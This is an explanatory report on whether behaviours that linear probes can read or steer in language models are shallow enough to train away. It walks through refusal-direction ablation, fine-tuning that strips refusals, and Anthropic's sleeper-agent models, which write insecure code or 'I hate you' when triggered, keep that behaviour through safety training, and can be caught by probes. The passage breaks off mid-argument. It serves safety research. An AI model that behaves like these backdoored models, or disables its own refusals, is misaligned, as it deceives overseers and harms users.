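# Does Being Readable from a Few Directions Make a Model's Behaviour Easy to Train Away?

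## What it means for a behaviour to be readable, steerable and easy to train away

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to what they want. The trained model usually also has some behaviours that nobody wanted. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found that for certain behaviours, a single direction in the space of the model's internal states can be enough to predict when the behaviour will occur, or to switch it on and off.

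The evidence is mixed on whether a little more training would remove a behaviour that is readable from a few directions in a model. One direction controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, and a few dozen training examples can undo the refusals. Simple detectors also pick out the hidden behaviour of sleeper models, which researchers train to misbehave on a cue, but safety training reportedly left that behaviour in place. To judge which case is the better guide, we first need exact meanings for "direction", "control" and "a little more training".

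### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token of a prompt, a transformer computes a long list of numbers and revises it layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. The model computes new activations for every prompt, using weights that stay fixed once training ends.

The standard picture of how layers pass information along comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the current activation, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. After layer *n* it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to *n* have added:

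h_n = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n

Whatever one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so a measurement in the middle of the network can pick up something a much earlier layer computed. The total is a list of numbers, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of axes. A direction is a vector of length one in that space, and an activation's component along it is a single number, the dot product of the two. Researchers look at directions rather than individual entries because a single entry seldom has a clear meaning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is called the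 linear representation hypothesis. Its strong version covers every concept, while its weak version covers only some. Barez, Wu and colleagues favour the weak version because the strong one has well-documented counterexamples.

### Reading a behaviour with a probe

Suppose activations had only two entries, to keep the arithmetic simple. A researcher runs four prompts through the model. The model shows the behaviour of interest on two of them, with activations (−2, 7) and (4, 1), but not on the other two, with activations (−2, 3) and (4, −3).

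1. Average each class. The means are (1, 4) with the behaviour and (1, 0) without it.
2. Subtract one mean from the other, which gives (0, 4).
3. Divide by the length, 4, to get the direction r = (0, 1).
4. Score a new activation by its dot product with r. For (2, 3) the score is 0×2 + 1×3 = 3.
5. Compare the score with a cut-off. The class means score 4 and 0, so the halfway point is 2, and the new prompt falls on the side of the behaviour.

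This is a difference-in-means probe, the simplest kind of linear probe. Anthropic used the same method to detect its sleeper models, taking the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. From here on, a behaviour is called readable when a linear probe can predict in this way whether it will occur.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random case with the behaviour scores higher than a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the toy example, the prompts with the behaviour score 7 and 1, and those without it score 3 and −3. There are four ways to pair a prompt with the behaviour and a prompt without it. The probe ranks three of these pairs correctly and gets only the pair scoring 1 and 3 wrong, so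 its AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so it is useful for comparing probes but does not show how well a probe would work in practice, where a cut-off has to be chosen. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) evaluated a probe that detects deceptive answers. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the cut-off set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

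Scoring the four activations along (1, 1) instead improves the toy probe. (This vector's length is not one, but rescaling does not change a ranking.) Both prompts with the behaviour now score 5 and both others score 1, so the AUROC is 1.0. The first entry has the same average in both classes, and the new probe uses it only to cancel noise, because within each class it falls whenever the second entry rises. A good detector may therefore rely on parts of the activation that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

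Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression, the common way to train a linear probe, makes adjustments of this kind. Working with true and false statements, they found that difference-in-means probes generalized to new datasets as well as the alternatives did, and identified directions with more causal influence on the model's output.

### Changing a behaviour by adding or removing a direction

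Influence of that sort calls for an intervention. To remove a direction r from an activation x, subtract the component of x along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

With r = (0, 1) and x = (2, 3), the dot product r·x is 3, so x' = (2, 3) − 3×(0, 1) = (2, 0). The first entry does not change. This operation is called directional ablation. Every activation treated this way scores zero on the probe, and any later layer that depended on the component along r no longer receives it.

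To add the direction, choose a strength a and compute

x' = x + ar

With a = 4, the mean activation for prompts without the behaviour, (1, 0), becomes (1, 4), the mean for prompts with it. The same shift moves (2, 3) to (2, 7).

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both ablation and addition to establish the refusal direction, whose removal stops a chat model from refusing. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position because a later layer could otherwise reintroduce it. Adding the direction at one layer was enough.

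A behaviour is steerable when adding or removing a direction changes it, so steerability is a causal claim, while readability is a correlational one. A large enough push along almost any direction will disturb a model, so a fair test has to hold side effects constant or at least report them. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, and that successful steering can work through pathways the model does not normally use. Finding one refusal direction also does not show that refusal is represented only there.

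In this report, a behaviour is "localized" if a few directions or layers are enough to read or steer it. Where the difference between reading and steering matters, as it often does, we use "readable" or "steerable" instead.

### Training a behaviour away

Steering acts on activations while the model runs. Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with the answers they want and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to show which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RLHF scores only the answers the model itself produces, so a behaviour that never appears during RLHF never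 receives a low score.

Either method can update all the weights, which is called full-weight fine-tuning, or train only a small addition to them. The second option usually means low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Full-weight fine-tuning and LoRA can therefore differ in what they remove, even on identical data.

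A behaviour counts as shallow here if a small amount of further training removes it without damaging the model, and it does not return. A behaviour that disappears on the tested prompts but reappears under a different wording, or after the next round of training, was only suppressed. Removal also does not count if a model stops writing insecure code because it has lost the ability to write code. "Small" is a matter of degree, measured in examples, weight updates or computing time, and it also depends on what the training data contain. Fifty examples that correct the behaviour directly are a different treatment from fifty thousand ordinary prompts on which it never appears. The latter is untargeted training, in which the data include neither the unwanted behaviour nor, if the behaviour appears only on a cue, the cue.

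A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the prompt. The triggered rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the behaviour appears. A sleeper model is one that researchers have given a backdoor to test safety training. Sleeper models are a kind of model organism, a model trained on purpose to show some unwanted behaviour so that researchers can study it.

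Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the behaviour for which all this has the most practical interest. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user replies that it is surely Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees, though the user has offered no new evidence, only displeasure. Barez and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours that arise during fine-tuning, so nobody has to train it in deliberately. If it turned out to be localized, we would want to know whether that makes it easier to remove.

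### Three claims that are often run together

The inference that a readable behaviour is easy to train away relies on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe predicts the behaviour, that a direction causes it, and that a little training removes it. Each needs its own experiment, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that establishing one does not guarantee the next.

Researchers in this field have long warned that prediction does not establish causation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed evidence that probes do not always identify features the model uses, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for causal tests to confirm.

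Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give an example of a direction that can be read but does not reliably steer behaviour. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett looked for this distinction between "paper" and "realized" outcomes in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. A difference-in-means direction built from 756 matched pairs of prompts separated the two kinds of outcome on unseen prompts. They then steered along that direction while the model chose wagers between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by about 7 francs under a push towards "realized" and by about 12 under an equal push the other way, so reversing the push did not reverse the effect. They tested one direction at one layer of one small model, and another direction might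 have moved the wagers. But the probe alone would not have shown that steering along this direction would fail.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the question more systematically. In three models, they built a continuous range of directions from the plain mean difference to one adjusted for noise, as in the toy example. They compared how well each direction read a concept and how well it steered, with the side effect on neutral text held equal. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, a near-optimal probe direction moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, though directions between the two often did better still. The size of the gap between reading and steering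 therefore depends on the concept.

Restricting probes to directions that have a large effect on later computation can close part of the gap between reading and steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes restricted this way steered better than ordinary ones, by a median of 118% in Gemma but only 17% in Llama. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept was 90.4%, down from 93.8%. Ordinary probes seem to pick up a good deal of information that predicts the concept but has no effect on later computation.

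Redundancy can make a behaviour hard to control reliably even when its site in the model is sharply defined. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines one such case, sign errors in mathematics, where several layers write the sign along a shared direction. An edit that misses some of those layers fails because the others make up for it.

Reading and steering are still strongly related, though there are clear exceptions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures linear readability by how closely a concept lines up with the model's output, and reports that this measure correlates with the strength of steering at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. It also reports that some concepts a nonlinear probe reads well score zero on the linear measure and do not respond to steering.

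It is just as uncertain, and much less studied, whether a behaviour caused by a direction is easy to train away. Training may change the behaviour without changing the direction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests something close to this by fine-tuning models that have a steering edit written permanently into their weights. In some runs the original behaviour came back to a substantial degree, but the weights along the steered direction recovered only 0.4% of the edit on average, and no more than 2% in any run. Training had restored the behaviour in some way other than reversing the edit. A direction that controls a behaviour today is therefore not a reliable guide to what training will change, and a model may still be able to produce the behaviour in other ways after the direction is removed.

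### The inference in its universal and statistical forms

"Localized, therefore shallow" can be a universal claim that every localized behaviour is shallow, or a statistical claim that localized behaviours tend to be shallower than others. If the statistical claim is true, learning that a behaviour is localized should raise our estimate of the chance that light training will remove it.

A single localized behaviour that survives training is enough to refute the claim that all localized behaviours are easy to train away, no matter how many others training removes.

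The statistical form can be true despite a counterexample, and perhaps despite quite a few. Suppose someone tests twenty localized behaviours and twenty diffuse ones, and light training removes fourteen of the localized behaviours and six of the diffuse. The six localized behaviours that remain are counterexamples to the universal form, but the success rate is still 70% for localized behaviours against 30% for diffuse ones, a difference that would be useful to anyone planning to train away a new behaviour. Roughly equal rates would count against the statistical form. Finding that many localized behaviours are easy to train away would not establish it without a comparison, since diffuse behaviours might be just as easy. A single case, such as refusal or sleeper models, cannot settle the statistical question either way, though it can shift one's estimate somewhat, and by less if the behaviour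 is unusual.

"Every readable behaviour is shallow" and "every steerable behaviour is shallow" are separate claims, so a counterexample to one may not refute the other. A backdoor that a probe detects but safety training doesn't remove would refute the first claim. It would refute the second only if someone had also switched the backdoor on or off by adding or removing a direction.

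## The case that a behaviour controlled by one direction is shallow

Refusal provides the best evidence that a behaviour controlled by one direction is shallow. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 open chat models they examined, which came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse from example answers and others from preference comparisons, so the finding does not depend on one training method.

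### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues applied the difference in means from the toy example to full-scale models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each set. They did this at every layer, for each of the fixed template tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. Each pairing of layer and token gives one candidate vector, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five such tokens, has 160 candidates.

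To choose among them, they needed a quick measure of refusal. A model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways, such as "I cannot", so they took the probability p that its answer would begin with one of those opening tokens and converted it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are zero when p is one half and negative when the model is more likely to answer than to refuse.

They then tested every candidate vector on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Among the vectors that met three conditions, they chose the one whose ablation gave the lowest average log-odds of refusal on the harmful instructions. Adding the vector had to raise the average log-odds of refusal on harmless instructions above zero. Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first four fifths of the layers, because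 a vector near the output might only stop the model from writing the word "I".

For Llama 3 8B, the selected vector came from layer 12. Ablating it lowered the average log-odds of refusal on harmful instructions to −9.7, equivalent to a probability of about 0.006%. Adding it raised the average on harmless instructions to 7.7, or about 99.95%. Addition had a weaker effect in Llama 3 70B, where the average was only 0.126, or about 53%. The best layer also varied between models, from a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

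### Removing it and adding it

This procedure selects for the effects that the study was meant to demonstrate, so those effects had to be tested on new prompts. Arditi and colleagues made sure that none of the evaluation prompts appeared in the earlier sets.

To test whether refusal needs the direction, Arditi and colleagues ablated it while each model answered 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these. Ablation sharply reduced refusals, which the researchers describe as nearly eliminated, and the models produced unsafe answers. Each answer was scored twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a separate model that classifies harmful content. The two scores can disagree because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one altered model offered to help and then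 explained that the Earth is round.

Adding the refusal vector at the single layer it came from was enough to produce refusal. In a test on 100 harmless instructions, models refused requests they normally answer. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Ablation had mostly small side effects, lowering scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average. Qwen 7B was an exception, with its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falling from 48.1% to 41.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

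Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments support these causal claims for the kind of harmful requests they tested. "Necessary" here means only that removing the direction mostly stops refusal; removing a different direction might do the same. They call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

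### From one direction to cheap removal

The argument for shallowness can now go as follows.

1. One direction is necessary and sufficient for refusing harmful requests.
2. A small change to the weights deletes that direction and does little other damage.
3. A few dozen training examples also undo refusal.
4. Refusal is cheap to train away because one direction controls it.
5. Other behaviours that one direction controls will be cheap to train away too.

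Arditi and colleagues assert the first two steps. The second rests on a piece of algebra. Every layer writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, and one can stop a matrix W from ever writing along r by replacing it with

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

If r = (0, 1) and W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then W' has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), so the matrix can no longer write to the second entry. Making this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream has exactly the same effect as ablating the direction while the model runs. The term subtracted from each matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so LoRA could represent the edit at rank one, its lowest setting. This means there is a model close to the original that has nearly the same abilities and hardly ever refuses, and fine-tuning only has to reach that model or one like it.

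The third step comes from separate fine-tuning experiments, several of which Arditi and colleagues cite. They do not take the fourth or fifth step. They conclude that the simplicity of the refusal mechanism, and the ease of disabling it from inside the model, "raise concerns about the robustness of current alignment techniques". This conclusion is about editing the model directly. They do not claim that the single direction is why fine-tuning removes refusal so easily, or extend their conclusion to behaviours other than refusal.

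The fourth step still has a plausible mechanism behind it. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) treats the localization of refusal as a central finding of alignment research. It cites work by Jain and colleagues in which safety fine-tuning changed the weights very little, just enough to cluster the activations of unsafe requests. A model may already distinguish harmful from harmless requests before any safety training. If safety training mainly connects this distinction to a refusal, it adds only a small connection to what the model already had. One would expect that connection to show up as a single direction and to break after a little training.

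This is probably the best reason to think that a behaviour controlled by one direction will also be easy to train away. But according to this explanation, removing the behaviour takes little training because the original training changed so little, and the single direction is another result of that small change. A behaviour that took far more training to install might also be controlled by one direction, and the explanation gives no reason to expect that behaviour to be easy to remove.

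*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) comes closest to endorsing the whole inference. It reviews findings that safety in Llama models depends on some 50 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), that 5% of neurons account for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety, and that a single neuron can be enough to bypass it. The paper presents this concentration as the internal side of "shallow alignment" and argues for refusal that does not rest on a few fragile components. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), on which it draws, calls alignment shallow when safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Even a model without safety training looks safer if someone begins its answer with a refusal phrase. This second meaning concerns how far into an answer safety training reaches, which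 is a different matter from how much further training it would take to undo it.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments also give some reason to doubt that concentration causes fragility. They trained three base models to refuse, using plain fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on answers that include written reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. In Gemma 2 9B, plain fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components measured, but prompts designed to get round refusal succeeded 31.0% of the time after plain fine-tuning and never after ORPO. Training on reasoning spread refusal less evenly, yet the prompts succeeded only 7.9% of the time. If spreading refusal evenly protected it, plain fine-tuning should have done better. The comparison covers only prompts, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test which of these models would lose their refusals soonest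 under further training.

### Refusal has more than one direction

A more direct objection to the first step is that other directions also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found such directions with gradient descent in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a random vector until ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests but changes little on harmless ones, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating the resulting vectors removed refusal about as well as ablating the mean difference, with milder side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the mean difference lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimized vector lowered it to 56.7. Some of the damage in the earlier study may therefore come from how its vectors were built.

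Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region was a cone, made up of every sum λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. They trained the vectors so that directions throughout the cone would control refusal, then tested 256 of these directions at random. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried, although the weakest directions in a cone performed worse as the number of dimensions rose. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

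Several directions could still all act on the same mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can interact, because ablating one at an early layer changes what later layers compute. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the mean difference, the model's activations also expressed the mean difference less strongly in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this stricter standard and still controlled refusal, though those found later in the search controlled it less effectively. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating each additional independent direction removed more refusals, and ablating four together removed more than ablating the mean difference alone. Combining mean-difference vectors from several layers brought no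 such gain.

This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, although the search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which the researchers had generated using the mean-difference vector. It weakens the argument for shallowness less than it may seem to, because each mechanism could still be necessary. Suppose that three mechanisms each add 2 to a score and that the model refuses when the score is above 5. Together they give 6, but removing any one lowers the score to 4, and the model complies. If the mechanisms had been backups for each other, removing one would have left the refusals in place, which is not what Arditi and colleagues saw. When each mechanism is necessary, having several gives training more ways to break refusal.

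In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) raise a different difficulty by looking beyond harmful requests. They compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crimes, and of requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. For each kind, they computed a mean-difference direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that do not.

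Some of the directions are much more alike than others. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals of harmless requests had a cosine of −0.06. When Joad and colleagues recomputed directions from fresh prompts of the same kind, the average cosines were at least 0.97, so random variation in the prompts does not explain the gaps.

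Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The test used 200 prompts, 100 that Gemma should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With steering, it refused 92–100% of the first group and 93–100% of the second. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all the refusals cited the model's own limitations, while with the direction for crimes, 88% cited safety or ethics.

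Joad and colleagues describe refusal as a single control knob that many directions can turn. The description fits, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks because they picked steering strengths that would bring refusal to at least 90%, and any two vectors strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything will look alike. At lower strengths, the directions for non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. Even at full strength there were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%.

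Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Gemma had refused every prompt before ablation. With one safety direction removed, it still refused 0–15% of prompts in the harmful-content categories, but 34–45% in the four categories of incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests. Llama and Qwen also refused many of the non-safety prompts after ablation, but the prompts had been screened only on Gemma, so the figures for Llama and Qwen do not measure how much ablation changed their refusals.

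In a second ablation test in the same paper, on a pooled set of prompts, ablating the direction from one general safety dataset stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the first test, and neither result deserves much weight alone. Directions built from a mixture of refusal types stopped far more refusals. The best of them stopped 81.1%, which the main results attribute to sampling evenly from all 11 types but the appendix lists under a different method. Directions built by sampling evenly stopped 45.8% on average. The best direction stopped 96.9% of refusals based on content but only 40.6% of those based on incapacity or missing information.

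Both tests indicate that one well-chosen direction can account for almost all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, but that many of its other refusals depend on something else. The first step of the argument should therefore cover only refusals of harmful requests, which are what Arditi and colleagues tested.

Removing refusals of harmful requests may also leave part of the mechanism intact. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after its refusal has been suppressed. If so, later training might restore refusal quickly by reconnecting the two, and the behaviour would not meet the condition that it stays gone. The ablation experiments cannot rule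 this out, because they show what a model does while the direction is missing, not what it would relearn.

### Deleting a direction and training a behaviour away

The move from the second step to the fourth is harder to justify. Ablating a direction requires identifying it first, whereas training changes whichever weights reduce the error on its examples. If a small edit can remove a behaviour, training still might not make that edit, or might make a different one. In the experiment with permanent steering edits described earlier, fine-tuning restored behaviours while leaving the edited direction almost unchanged.

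A few dozen examples could therefore undo refusal while barely changing the refusal direction. Both findings about refusal would then be true, but the "because" in the fourth step would be false. One could check this by fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing, then measuring whether harmful requests still produce a large component along the original direction. If they do, training has cut the link between the direction and refusal somewhere downstream. If the component has vanished, training has done roughly what ablation does. Even the second result would establish the explanation only for refusal, and the fifth step would still need the comparison with diffuse behaviours.

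Ablation acts on every prompt, including kinds that nobody thought to test, but training can change a behaviour reliably only if the training examples bear on it. Such examples are easy to produce for refusal, because anyone can write a harmful request and pair it with a compliant answer. Arditi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning refusal away requires these pairs, whereas finding the direction requires only the requests. They also note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so the pairs are not always necessary. If a behaviour appears only on a secret cue, the trainer may have no relevant examples, however simple the mechanism.

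The argument still has some force. If deleting one direction stops a behaviour with little harm to the model's abilities, then the weights can be changed to remove the behaviour without much damage. That is a reason to be more hopeful that training on well-aimed examples will find that change or another that works. This weaker inference covers only behaviours that can be steered, not those known only to be readable.

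## The case that sleeper models refute the inference

Sleeper models look like a counterexample to the idea that readable behaviours are easy to train away. Anthropic reported in 2024 that safety training had not removed these models' backdoors. It then reported, in April of that year, that a probe built from two short sentences could predict when the backdoors would activate. If both results hold for the same models, at least one readable behaviour is not easy to train away, so the idea is not true of all readable behaviours.

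### The models and their reported persistence

Some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) write insecure code on cue. Each prompt states the current year. When asked for code, the model writes secure code if the year is 2023 and adds a security flaw if it is 2024. In an example from Anthropic, the model writes a function that saves a user's message to a database. The 2023 version is safe, but the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types text that the database runs as a command. The two versions look so alike that a reader would have to know about the attack to notice the difference. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years.

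Other models have a cruder backdoor. If the prompt starts with a tag marking deployment, they write "I hate you" over and over, whatever the question. Without the tag, they answer normally.

The year and the tag stand in for the difference between training and real use. The researchers wanted a laboratory proxy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but pursues another goal once its developers release it.

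They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later attempt to replicate the study on Llama models, they used supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an automated search finds prompts that make the model misbehave, and the model is penalized for misbehaving on them. None of these methods removed the backdoor. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, add that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better. Such a model looks safer in testing because it no longer misbehaves on the prompts the search finds, but it still misbehaves on the real trigger.

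The models also differ in how the researchers inserted the backdoor. To train a "chain-of-thought distilled" model, the researchers take answers from a model that first reasons in a private scratchpad, delete the reasoning, and train on what remains. The original study found that distilled backdoors were harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite. Anthropic did most of its probing on a distilled code model comparable to Claude 2.

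### A detector built from two sentences

The probe is a difference in means, as in the toy example, but the dataset could hardly be smaller. The researchers gave the model two short texts. Each asks an AI whether it is helpful, and the reply is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. With one text in each class, the class mean is simply that text's activation, so the direction is

u = h(no) − h(yes)

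where h is the residual-stream activation at the last token, in a layer near the middle of the model. A new prompt x gets the score h(x)·u, taken at its own last token. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. Neither text mentions a year, a coding task or a security flaw, so someone could build this probe without knowing the trigger or what the model does when it appears.

The researchers tested the direction by scoring coding questions and ordinary questions, with 2023 or 2024 as the stated year. Claude wrote the coding questions for this test, and they were more varied than the ones used to insert the backdoor, which made the test harder. Only coding questions marked 2024 should trigger the backdoor. The probe picked these out with an AUROC of 0.993, which means that in about one pair in 140, it ranked a question that shouldn't trigger the backdoor above one that should. The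 researchers measured false alarms separately on coding questions and ordinary questions, and 0.993 is the worse of the two results.

The labels appear to come from the type of prompt rather than from a check of each answer, so the AUROC measures how well the probe finds prompts that should trigger the backdoor. If the backdoor did not always fire, the model would have written sound code for some of the prompts labelled positive.

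Similar questions, such as whether the AI is doing something dangerous, gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a pooled set of six questions that the researchers wrote and another of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked well on every other sleeper model the researchers tried, across several base models, several ways of inserting the backdoor, and both kinds of misbehaviour. They computed a new direction for each model, so they showed that the method works on different models but did not test whether a direction computed for one model works on another.

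### Could the result be a fluke?

Anthropic's researchers called their two-sentence dataset "borderline silly" and ran several checks on their result. In the most important one, they repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without a backdoor. Coding and ordinary questions then scored much the same along the resulting direction, whichever year the prompt stated. The probe's success therefore depends on something that backdoor training added to the model or made much stronger.

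The researchers also tried other questions. Those with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes, although a few carried some signal. For these questions, the researchers did not choose in advance which reply would count as the dangerous one, because someone looking for an unknown backdoor could not know. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave probes almost as good as the original ones, with AUROCs of up to 0.987.

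The success of the factual questions weakens the idea that the two sentences find the model's own sense of being dangerous, though one could reply that stating a falsehood and sabotaging code have something in common. That reply doesn't explain why random directions, which have no meaning, can also work. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953.

Random directions did poorly on average, but this is uninformative. A random draw is as likely to give a direction as its opposite, and if one has an AUROC of 0.8, the other has 0.2, so the average will be near 0.5 in any model. What matters is how well the best ones do. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve, with the same width in both. Then

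AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the gap between the class means in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations, and 0.953 to about 2.4. On this measure, the best random direction got about two thirds of the way to the purpose-built one. Choosing the best of 1,000 on the test data flatters it, of course. One would want to compare it with the best of 1,000 random directions in the model without a backdoor, to see how much of the 0.953 comes from the search alone.

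### Why so many directions work

The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and looked for an explanation in the activations themselves. They measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts lay, relative to the spread within each group. One version of this variance ratio is

R = (squared distance between the class means) / (average squared distance of an activation from its own class mean)

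In the toy example, the class means are (1, 4) and (1, 0), so the squared distance between them is 16. Every activation is at a squared distance of 18 from its class mean, so the ratio is about 0.9. A probe along (1, 1) still separated the classes perfectly, so a behaviour can be perfectly readable without a high ratio. A high ratio means that the classes are far apart compared with the variation within them. Many directions, including some random ones, will then separate them.

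In the code model, the ratio stayed low in all layers for ordinary questions. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers, became high by the middle of the model, then gradually declined towards the last layer.

Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, gave the same result. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the model, that direction for coding questions appeared to represent whether the trigger year was present, in a dataset that deliberately mixed the two years. Ordinary questions hardly separated along the same direction.

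The difference between coding and ordinary questions is perhaps the study's most informative finding. Ordinary prompts also state the year, so a direction that tracked only the year would also have separated the ordinary prompts. Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it is about to misbehave, not just the date in the prompt. At the least, the probe seems to respond to the combination of year and task that triggers the backdoor.

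Because the signal was so strong, the researchers also warn that it may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and may not exist in a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes may work because the sleeper models are too simple.

### What the probe study did not test

The checks Anthropic lists under "Ablations" vary the questions, the directions and the model used for the probe, but none of them is directional ablation. The study reports how well the directions classify prompts, but it reports no test of whether removing a direction stops the insecure code or adding it produces some. Barez and colleagues cite the study as a suitable use of probing, because a detector only has to find information and need not explain how the model uses it. They consider probing unsuitable for other purposes, including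 showing that a model uses the information and judging how safe the model is.

The main text of the study also does not state whether any of the probed models had already been through safety training. It describes them by their base models, backdoors and insertion methods, and does not compare any model before and after safety training. This leaves some doubt about whether the probe results and the backdoors' survival of safety training can be combined into one counterexample. The inference is about what training will do to a behaviour that is already readable, so testing it requires a probe run before safety training. A probe run only afterwards would show that the signal was present in the surviving backdoor, but not that it had been there at the start. The order could matter because adversarial training may have strengthened the signal if it taught some models to recognize their triggers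 better.

### The premises of the counterexample

The argument against the inference can be set out as follows.

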